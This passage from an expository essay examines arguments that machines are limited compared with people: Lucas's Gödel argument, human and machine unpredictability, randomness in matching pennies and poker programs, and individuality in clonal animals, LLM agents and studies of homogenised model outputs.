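If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself, because he is claiming that he can't consistently do so. If he avoids asserting it for that reason, the sentence is true, and everybody except Lucas can say so. We don't conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from the rest of us.

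The parallel isn't perfect, because G is an ordinary statement about whole numbers, while Whiteley's sentence is closer to the paradox "this sentence is false". But Whiteley's example still shows that someone can fail on a sentence designed to defeat them without being any less able than the people who succeed.

Visser doubts that a contest of any kind is the right way to compare people with machines. A contest needs a neutral criterion of success, one that doesn't rely on a theory of what makes us human. Otherwise we would be assuming what the contest is meant to prove. Chess has such a criterion, since a machine can check who has won. But this kind of criterion leaves out what Visser considers most human, such as wanting to win and controlling one's nerves. He compares the machine to Grendel, the monster in *Beowulf*. Grendel is far stronger than the warriors he kills, but strength alone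 doesn't make him a hero, because a hero also has to accept the possibility of death.

Visser thinks that programs may eventually beat us at any task with a clear, testable aim, and that this is "no big deal" for the value of humanity. He therefore doesn't argue for a limit on machine performance. His objection also means that a machine's victories don't show that it has the qualities he values in people.

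Adam Olszewski uses a contest but gets the opposite result from Lucas. In *Will a human always outsmart a computer?* (2022), he takes outsmarting a machine to mean preventing it from completing its task, and models this on the Banach–Mazur game from mathematics. In his simplified version, the machine and the human take turns choosing whole numbers forever, producing one infinite sequence. The machine wins if the sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance.

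Olszewski chooses the set of sequences in which the machine's own numbers follow some computable pattern. The machine can win by playing 7 every time, whatever the human plays. He concludes that an ordinary user will always lose to a correctly written program. But this result follows from how he set up the game. Most programs that people want to outsmart, such as chess programs, have goals that an opponent can obstruct.

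Olszewski also considers a different winning set, which gives the human a winning strategy. The machine wins exactly when the whole sequence, including the human's numbers, is computable. The human can make the sequence differ from every computable one, by the same counting argument that shows that some functions have no program. But this requires a numbered list of the computable sequences, which no program can produce. If both players follow programs, the whole sequence is computable and the machine wins. To win, the human therefore needs either a die or a power that no Turing machine has, which is what Lucas was trying to prove that humans have. A die would work because an endless series of random throws is almost certain not to be computable, but winning that way would hardly show that the human is more intelligent.

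Olszewski notes an exception to his conclusion. *Crackers*, people who break into programs, outsmart them by breaking the rules of the game. He also says it isn't clear how seriously to take his negative answer.

### What the argument would limit

Even if Lucas were right, he would have shown very little about performance. He accepts that machines may do better than people in nearly all respects, and he calls the question he says they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He says he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior.

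Success in mathematics therefore can't refute him. However many difficult theorems an AI system proves, it may still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence, and that one failure is enough for the argument. For the same reason, the argument is no reason to expect AI systems to fail at mathematics that people want done. Mathematicians rarely need the Gödel sentence of a particular machine, and if they did, they could use a second machine with stronger axioms.

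Incompleteness sometimes affects statements that mathematicians care about. Goodstein's theorem, about sequences of whole numbers that grow enormously before falling to zero, is true but unprovable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Mathematicians prove it by using stronger axioms about infinite sets, and a computer can use the same axioms. To establish a limit on machines here, a critic would have to show that people can keep discovering trustworthy new axioms in a way that no machine can match, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that.

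The argument is even less relevant to tasks outside mathematics, such as driving a car or treating a patient, because they don't require anyone to prove a Gödel sentence. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so a machine could in principle produce all of it. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person could do, not with the record of what they have done. His reply is reasonable if the question is whether minds are machines. But we judge performance by what people and machines actually do, and a machine could in principle produce any finite record of work.

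Lucas didn't rule out an artificial mind. He allowed that a sufficiently complex construction of valves and relays might stop being predictable from its parts and begin "to have a mind of its own". It might then answer its Gödel question correctly. In that case, he would have said that its makers had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in his sense.

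## Can human unpredictability be built in?

Lucas thought that a machine complex enough to stop being predictable might have a mind of its own. Many people connect being hard to predict with being human. In *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, Harel and Marron (2023) list differences that typical people might see between humans and machines, one of which is that human behaviour is supposedly more random and less predictable. If so, machines should be at a disadvantage wherever keeping an opponent guessing helps, as in card games, sport and war.

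"Unpredictable" can mean three things, though. An event is *random* if nothing anyone could know beforehand determines it, as most physicists believe about the moment when a radium atom decays. A process is *too complex to forecast* if something determines the outcome but nobody can work it out in time. Turing's small program at Manchester, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, was like this for anyone who didn't know its rules. Finally, people can *defy a prediction* by doing something other than what they were told they would do.

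Something can be unpredictable in one of these ways and not in the others. A tossed coin is effectively random but can't defy anyone. A child who always does the opposite of what her father predicts is easy for him to predict, as long as he doesn't tell her his prediction.

### Turing's roulette wheel

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) observed that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a program completely determines what a computer does. He suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will although nobody can tell this from our behaviour. In the second case, even a perfect imitation would be a sham. He didn't know how to decide between these views, but on either one a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will.

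In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing suggested making the machine's behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that even this isn't necessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. For example, start with 7 and repeatedly multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. This produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again. An observer might soon notice that odd and even numbers alternate, but the *pseudo-random* generators in today's computers use much larger numbers and better-hidden rules. Many processors also contain a circuit that produces randomness by measuring electrical noise.

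Turing didn't believe that a random element would make a machine think. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, similarly argues that quantum chance adds randomness to decisions but not freedom. He finds the unpredictability of computation more interesting, because a deterministic process can reach decisions that nobody can foresee, including the decider, whether that is a person or a computer. Suppes, in *Explaining the Unpredictable*, goes further and sees no major conceptual difference between unpredictability in human affairs and unpredictability elsewhere.

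### Predictions that people set out to defy

A roulette wheel doesn't respond to predictions about it, but people do. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that this makes some human choices unpredictable in principle. He was thinking of people who care more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they take. Such people could choose with a randomiser, which would leave a predictor facing n options right only one time in n. But Scriven thought that they could also work out the prediction and violate it. His proof runs as follows:

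1. The predictor infers the choice from certain information.
2. The chooser has the same information, and enough time to draw the same inference.
3. If the information implies that the chooser will take option A, the chooser knows this and takes something else.
4. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

Predicting the opposite doesn't help. If the predictor expects the chooser to dodge and changes "left" to "right", then "right" is the prediction, and the chooser can work that out too.

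Scriven also described an experiment to show that he could defy even a predictor who knew everything. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. An all-knowing predictor would have to choose one of the same two answers, so each guess has a one in two chance of matching the predictor's. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is only 1 in 1,024. Since Scriven has falsified every guess, he has almost certainly falsified at least one of the predictor's answers.

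In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis, who also criticised Lucas, and Jane Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. The proof assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing power. The predictor needs enough to finish the prediction, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. The chooser needs enough to duplicate the prediction. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the amount each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

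Suppose each side can finish only if it can do more steps than the other. If the predictor can do 2,000 steps and the chooser 1,000, the predictor finishes, the chooser doesn't, and the prediction can come true. If we swap the numbers, the predictor can't finish and has to guess. Scriven's proof requires both to finish, but no pair of numbers allows that.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who escapes it, but they deny that this implies a single chooser who escapes every predictor. Similarly, "everyone has a mother" doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother. Giving the chooser unlimited time wouldn't help either, because if the predictor also had unlimited time, the two might calculate forever, each waiting for the other's result.

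This objection is a good one when the prediction is secret, but when the predictor announces it, the chooser has nothing to calculate. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay discussed this simpler case using a choice between porridge and prunes for breakfast. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows the complete state of your brain and hands you a prediction. Reading it changes your brain, so the observer's information is out of date. If the observer tries to allow for this, the prediction may change, and its effect on you may change too. If brains are deterministic, an observer who kept quiet could still be right.

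MacKay separated voluntary from involuntary actions by whether a person can contradict a prediction of them. You can always contradict a prediction about what you'll eat for breakfast, but a sneeze that has already begun will come whatever anyone predicts. He reserved the word "spontaneous" for actions that depend on physically undetermined events in the brain, if there are any. He thought such events might give us new and unbidden ideas but wouldn't make our choices any freer.

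A prediction can come true even if publishing it affects the outcome. Suppose a forecast discourages some of a candidate's supporters, so that her percentage of the vote is 78 minus half the forecast. A pollster who publishes 52 per cent will be right, because 78 − 26 = 52. Herbert Simon had shown that such a number exists when the vote responds smoothly to the forecast. Scriven replied that the response may jump. If the candidate gets 45 per cent whenever the forecast puts her above 50, and 55 per cent otherwise, no published number can be right.

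An announced prediction is therefore bound to fail only if the chooser's response always falsifies it. A very short program can do that:

> Read the prediction. If it is "left", go right. Otherwise, go left.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that such a device would be easy to build, and asks what would happen if it met an intelligence that knew all the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe. Philosophers still disagree about the answer, but the puzzle arises for a box with two lights as much as for a person. Scriven wrote that the motive to defy predictions is "a simple matter to program", and Lewis and Richardson allow the chooser to be a suitable robot.

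The ability to defy a prediction therefore doesn't separate people from machines. MacKay's test would class the program's turns with your choice of breakfast, which suggests that the test leaves out something important about voluntary action. MacKay didn't use the test to set a limit on machines, and in *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985) he argued that any attempt to specify behaviour that no machine could produce is bound to fail if the machine can perform physical experiments as well as follow rules. A computer that reads a noise circuit arguably does both.

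### Matching pennies

Opponents rarely announce their predictions, so in a real contest each side has to guess what the other expects. The simplest such contest is *matching pennies*. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices are the same, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose you are trying to avoid a match, and you switch from your previous choice of heads or tails in 60 per cent of rounds. A matcher who notices this can always bet that you will switch, and will win about 60 rounds in every 100. If you toss a fair coin instead, a matcher who plays heads with probability q wins with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2. This is one half whatever q is, even if the matcher knows your whole history and character.

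A *mixed strategy* gives each option a probability and leaves the choice to chance. In matching pennies, choosing heads or tails with equal probability guarantees that you win half the rounds on average, but no more, even against a very predictable opponent. To do better, you have to bet on a pattern in your opponent's choices, and your bets may then form a pattern that someone else can use.

Choosing at random is more useful when there are more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, a defender who concentrates all the anti-missile missiles at one city has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks a city at random, the defence succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time with two cities and 15 per cent with five.

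### How programs bluff

The right mixture is often uneven. Suppose there is £100 in a poker pot, and on the last round a player bets another £100, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff with a worthless one. The opponent has to pay £100 to see the cards, and gains £200 if the bet was a bluff. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who calls three times will on average gain £200 once and lose £100 twice, so calling is no better than folding. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time. If half the bets are bluffs, the opponent can call every time and gain an average of £50 per call.

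Many poker programs learn such mixtures by *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays against itself and calculates how much better it would have done with each option it passed up. It adds up these "regrets" and gives more probability to the options with the largest totals. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

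In 2015 four professionals beat a program called Claudico at two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. The Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) quotes one of them, Bjorn Li, who said that a human player always tries "to get in people's heads" but couldn't do that with Claudico, because it just played according to its algorithms. Two years later its successor, Libratus, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, where the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply.

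The same approach works in other games of hidden information, such as Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash learned a mixed strategy for Stratego by playing against itself, and in 2022 it won 84 per cent of its games against expert human players online.

Li's remark shows that a player can follow an algorithm and still be hard to read. The algorithm specifies how often to bluff and picks the occasions at random. A rival could know every probability in the program and still not know whether a given bet is a bluff. The program wins money by bluffing, though it presumably has no wish to deceive anyone.

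### People as random-number generators

Scriven thought it comparatively easy for people without a randomiser to invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. Two machines built in the 1950s at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, had already given reason to doubt that people often manage this.

David Hagelbarger built the larger one. His 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, explains that a machine able to adjust to a changing environment might help a telephone company serve large numbers of people with changing needs. SEER played matching pennies and distinguished eight situations by whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated its choice, and whether it had won the last round. For each situation it kept a counter from −3 to +3, which recorded whether repeating or switching would have won more often. It made the choice the counter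 indicated if that had worked on the last two occasions, made it with odds of three to one if that had worked once, and otherwise chose at random.

In 9,795 rounds against people, SEER won 5,218, or 53.3 per cent. The advantage is small, but luck alone would produce a result this good less than once in ten billion such series.

Claude Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and kept track of the human's habits instead of its own. Suppose you lose, switch and lose again. If you switched next on both of the last two occasions this happened, the machine predicts that you will switch this time too. If you did different things on those two occasions, it chooses at random. According to Shannon's memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine played at random until it found a pattern.

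The machine stores two past choices for each of eight situations, which takes only 16 bits of memory. With this memory it "beat all comers", according to a South China Morning Post review of a book on prediction by William Poundstone. There seems to be no published count of its rounds against people that is comparable to the count for Hagelbarger's machine.

LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes the opening of the memo, where Shannon compares two ways to play. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, recommended the mixed strategy. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all the marbles at his school by judging how cunning each opponent is. Shannon thought his machine was closer to Poe's method.

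The engineers connected their two machines through an umpire machine and let them play several thousand rounds. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and got an average score of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. Their own program, which looks for longer patterns, beat Shannon's by an average of about 114 to 86 over 200 rounds. It also usually beat people, but in too few games to give a reliable figure. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes another modern program, which keeps revising its model of how the human player makes decisions.

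Shannon's machine is itself predictable to anyone who knows its rules. If you did the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine bets that you will do it again, so you can do the opposite and win for certain. Your last two choices in that situation now differ, so the next time it comes up the machine plays at random and you have an even chance. If you repeat your latest choice in that round, you can win for certain the time after. You would therefore win about three-quarters of the rounds, but you would have to keep track of all eight situations in your head.

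Later research found that people consistently switch between heads and tails too often when they try to be random. In a 1997 review, Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold concluded that people's attempts switch about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin. They also concluded that people judge sequences with this higher switching rate to be the most random, so a fair coin's long runs look suspicious to us.

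Most people are poor at being random without help, but skill and training reduce the bias. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in Grand Slam tennis matches and found that players won about equally often serving to either side, as a good mix of serves requires, but still switched sides too often. In experiments published in 1986, Allen Neuringer gave students feedback on several statistical measures of their sequences. After long practice, their sequences passed those tests as well as a computer's.

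### Centaur and predictable choices

Matching pennies is a narrow test, because the players are trying to be unpredictable. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues studied a much wider range of choices in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which Nature published in July 2025. They built a model called Centaur by taking the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and training it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning by trial and error.

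Training left Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to about 0.15 per cent of the original number. At each choice, Centaur takes the instructions and everything the participant has done so far as input, and assigns a probability to each possible response. The researchers tested it on people whose data they had kept out of the training. The typical probability (the geometric mean) it assigned to the responses they made was about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat those models in almost every experiment, and also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

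In another test, Centaur had to predict the responses of people and of artificial players in four economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time about the people but only 35 per cent of the time about the artificial players. This shows that a program can be harder to predict than a person, at least for a predictor trained on human choices, as Centaur was. It doesn't show that people are generally easier to predict than machines.

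Several psychologists have questioned whether Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur often kept predicting what people had done in the original experiment, so it may rely partly on patterns in the choices and too little on the task itself. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well, but report that when it generates a whole series of choices by itself, the results differ systematically from human behaviour.

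These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less to predictability, because a predictor can exploit a pattern without explaining it, as Shannon's relays did. Still, 64 per cent is far from certainty, and most of the participants had no reason to hide their intentions. Centaur also predicts the next step in a controlled task, which is much easier than predicting what a particular person will do with their life.

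### Language models asked for random choices

A language model can be a poor source of random choices, even though chance plays a part in most of what it writes. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so uneven probabilities produce uneven results. If a model that has to pick a number from 1 to 10 gives 7 a probability of 80 per cent, it will answer 7 about 80 times in 100.

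In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), Javier Coronado-Blázquez asked several models for random numbers and found that they often gave nearly the same answer every time. The most common answers varied with the model and the language of the prompt. He attributes this pattern to the training data, which reflect people's favourite numbers.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a larger test of 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When a model produced 1,000 numbers in one reply, it typically passed the statistical test for only 13 per cent of the distributions. When the researchers requested each of the 1,000 numbers separately, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. This is probably because a model writing a long list can use its earlier numbers to balance the later ones, whereas each separate request starts from the same skewed probabilities.

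The bias can be dangerous. In February 2026 the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, in separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one came up 18 times. An attacker who knew which model someone had used could try that model's most common passwords first.

Changing the prompt can help a good deal. Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba, in *String Seed of Thought* (2025), tell the model to write a random-looking string of characters first and then calculate its choice from the string. For example, it might add up code numbers for the characters and choose heads if the total is even. Small irregularities in a long string affect the total in ways that the model's preference for heads doesn't control. With some models, the results came close to those of a pseudo-random generator. Scriven recommended much the same kind of improvised procedure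 to people. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) has the model accept or reject coin flips it is shown, which also reduces the bias substantially but doesn't eliminate it.

A random-number tool removes the bias from the choice, because the generator picks the number and the model only passes it on. The model still has to call the tool, specify the right probabilities and use the result unchanged. An agent that does this at matching pennies wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, and so does a person who tosses a coin.

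## Can identical machines become individuals?

Deciding by coin toss can make someone hard to predict, but it doesn't give them a character. According to the argument from individuality, copies of a program are interchangeable, so machines lack the variety and the personal standpoint that human achievement comes from. Harel and Marron list a mild version of this among common beliefs, namely that different people working on the same task vary more than different machines of the same model. Turing's phrase about "diversity of behaviour" can also be read this way.

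### Three meanings of individuality

*Distinctiveness* means consistently behaving differently from others, like a chess player who nearly always attacks. A group has *variety* when its members behave differently from one another. *A life of one's own* means having a particular past and caring how things go from one's own point of view.

Being unique doesn't by itself improve performance. If someone perfectly duplicated a great pianist overnight, neither pianist would be unique, but both would play as well as the original did. The original's history mattered because it produced the skill, which the duplicate has without having lived through that history. Being easy to copy is therefore an advantage for machines, since every copy of a trained program is skilled from the start.

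Variety can improve a group's performance. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Three copies of one judge, who all make the same mistakes, are still right only 80 per cent of the time. Similarly, a team that needs new ideas gains little from members who all think of the same ones.

Whether a machine has a life of its own matters mainly to claims about understanding, such as Jefferson's demand that a sonnet come from felt emotions. The claim that a machine without such a life will write worse books is about performance, and readers could test it by comparing books without knowing who wrote them.

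### How identical animals become different

Identical twins share their genes and often their home, but don't behave identically. Freund and colleagues (2013) studied how such differences arise in mice. *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, from Science in the Classroom, reprints their paper with notes. Forty young female mice from one inbred strain lived together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio chip, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

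The researchers measured *roaming entropy*, which is high when a mouse spreads its time evenly over the enclosure. A mouse that spends a quarter of its time at each of four places scores 2 bits. One that spends 97 per cent of its time at one place and 1 per cent at each of the other three scores about 0.24 bits.

The variance of the mice's cumulative scores rose 22-fold during the experiment, which exaggerates the change because each final score adds up the roaming from four periods. If every mouse had kept the same habits throughout, the totals would have ended up four times as far apart, and their variance would have risen 16-fold. But a mouse's early roaming didn't reliably predict how its roaming would change, so much of the final difference seems to have developed during the experiment. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports a similar experiment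 with 38 mice. It used a separate average for each period, and the differences between mice still grew.

Mice that roamed more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the number of new neurons.

These mice lived together, so they might have become different by taking on different social roles. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) tested this with the Amazon molly, an all-female species whose young are clones. The researchers put some newborn fish straight into separate compartments, where a sponge let water through but kept the fish from seeing or touching one another. Other fish lived with siblings for their first 7 or 28 days and were then separated.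 At seven weeks, the researchers filmed each of 94 fish in four tests and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation, even among fish isolated from birth. The rest was mostly variation in the same fish from one test to the next. Time spent with siblings made no detectable difference.

Bierbach and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The fish may have had slightly different food or water, differed in the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off, or developed differently by chance. Later work suggests that the differences begin early. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* reports that clonal fish already differ in activity on their first day of life. *Born This Way*, which tracked 107 fish for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days, concludes that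 individuality begins before birth.

Feedback can then enlarge a small difference. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that behaviour changes the brain, which in turn affects later behaviour. A mouse that happens to explore a little more may become better suited to exploring, and so explore even more.

### Chance and feedback in machines

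A simple mathematical model shows how chance and feedback can make identical systems diverge. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. An early run of red makes further reds more likely, and the proportion of red eventually settles at some level. Before the first draw, every level between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, so two urns that start identical will almost certainly settle at different levels.

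A computer can easily run this process. Donald Michie's matchbox machine worked in a similar way, adding beads for moves that had led to wins. Two copies that played different opponents would therefore have come to play differently.

Learned systems also diverge, much as the clonal fish did. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to determine whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies saw the same examples, but the order of the examples and some of the starting numbers were random. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

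Machines can diverge even though anyone who records the random numbers can repeat their training exactly, which nobody can do with a fish. Being able to repeat the training means only that engineers can prevent the divergence if they want to.

Copies of a finished language model are a harder case, because they usually share the same fixed parameters. They can still differ in their experiences if the software around the model stores a record of them. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid. All ten used the same small Llama 2 model and began without memories or assigned personalities, so they differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, every agent wrote a message to any others within five squares, updated a written summary of events and chose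 where to move.

Agents that met began to share things they had made up. Some groups talked about a cave or hidden treasure, although the grid contained only the agents, and hashtags spread from one agent to its neighbours. The researchers also gave the agents the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, and by the end there were five types among them. In ten runs where the agents could not exchange messages, fewer types emerged.

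This is weak evidence of distinctiveness. Many of the agents' scores were near the boundary between two types, where changing a few answers would change the type. One agent had a different type from the others at the start, when only its name and position could have caused the difference. Takata and colleagues gave the questionnaire only at the beginning and the end, so they didn't establish that the new personalities were stable, whereas Bierbach and colleagues tested each fish four times. There seems to be no published exact replication.

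A larger experiment provides better evidence that an agent's history affects its behaviour. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated world of 50 agents ten times, because they thought too many claims about such worlds rest on a single run. The agents began with different written personas, so the experiment doesn't test whether identical agents diverge. But the researchers also swapped memories between agents without changing their personas. Across 20 pairs, an agent that received another's memories moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the other's results on a set of personality tests. Swapping the personas had a slightly smaller effect.

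All 20 pairs included the same agent, which had a strongly authoritarian persona, so the effect might be smaller with other agents. Still, the result suggests that an agent's history can make it behave distinctively. That history is also a file, which anyone with access can copy into another agent. Whether the agent has a life of its own in the fuller sense depends on whether anything matters to it, which a personality test can't determine.

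### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The strongest evidence for the argument from individuality is that language models often give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as for slogans, stories and ideas, from real conversations with chatbots. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. They report detailed results for 25 models.

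To compare the answers, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing a direction, with similar directions for texts with similar content. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

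When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river. Models' answers sometimes matched word for word, as when two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with 15 newer models. Average similarity within a model was nearly the same, at 0.805, but they dispute what it means. Answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

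This removes much, but not all, of the apparent effect. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among the pairs with different ideas. Of the newer models' metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent included a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither study measured how much people's answers vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might favour the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people, using standard creativity tests such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' answers resembled one another more than the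 people's did. Harel and Marron's popular belief therefore seems right about many current language models.

### Does AI make people's writing more alike?

Similar answers from models could also make their users more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some writers had no help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers generally rated stories higher when the writers had access to AI ideas, and the less creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though the stories by writers with access to it were more similar to one another.

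*Homogenization effects of large language models on human creative ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) reports a similar effect in a study of 36 people. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used a deck of cards with creative suggestions.

The effect isn't inevitable. In *How AI ideas affect the creativity, diversity, and evolution of human ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed over 800 people a mixture of AI ideas and earlier participants' ideas before they wrote their own. When the share of AI ideas was high, the group's ideas became more varied, though not individually more creative. One difference is that these people saw AI ideas alongside human ones, whereas the story writers were given ideas only from GPT-4.

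### Computation or training?

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) comes close to testing whether computation itself makes language models alike. People wrote essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained further on people's judgements of its answers. The essays became significantly less varied with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Both models run on the same kind of computer and do the same kind of arithmetic, so if computation were the cause, both should have reduced variety to much the same degree. The further training is the more likely cause.

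Such training could reduce variety. Developers often train a second program to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the model to score well with it. Suppose readers like a river metaphor and a thief metaphor equally, but the program scores the river slightly higher. A model that only maximised its score would always choose the river. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers, and found that the programs' scores matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

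This probably isn't the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but mention that different companies may train on overlapping data or on text written by other models.

Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Changing how the software draws words.** Jiang and colleagues tried a method called min-p, which is meant to allow more variety. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.7.
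- **Changing the request.** Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became more varied by most measures, and the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be chance.
- **Changing the training.** Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, gave extra weight to good answers that differed from other answers to the same request. Their best small model produced stories about as varied as a collection written by people, with quality similar to that of GPT-4o.

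The training result is the strongest evidence against a limit in principle, because it comes from an ordinary language model on an ordinary computer. But it concerns one type of writing, and the researchers measured variety with software, so it doesn't show that models now match people's variety in general.

### Models of particular people

Another way to give machines more variety is to model them on different people. That requires a program to learn what distinguishes one person from another.

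Chess players can often be identified by their moves. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a program to summarise a player's style as a list of numbers. With 100 games from each player, it picked the right person out of thousands of candidates 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the first 15 moves of each game, so that the program couldn't rely on favourite openings, it was still right 86 per cent of the time.

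Programs can also compete with people at judging personality. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) predicted people's personality scores from the Facebook pages they had liked. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with the people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' ratings.

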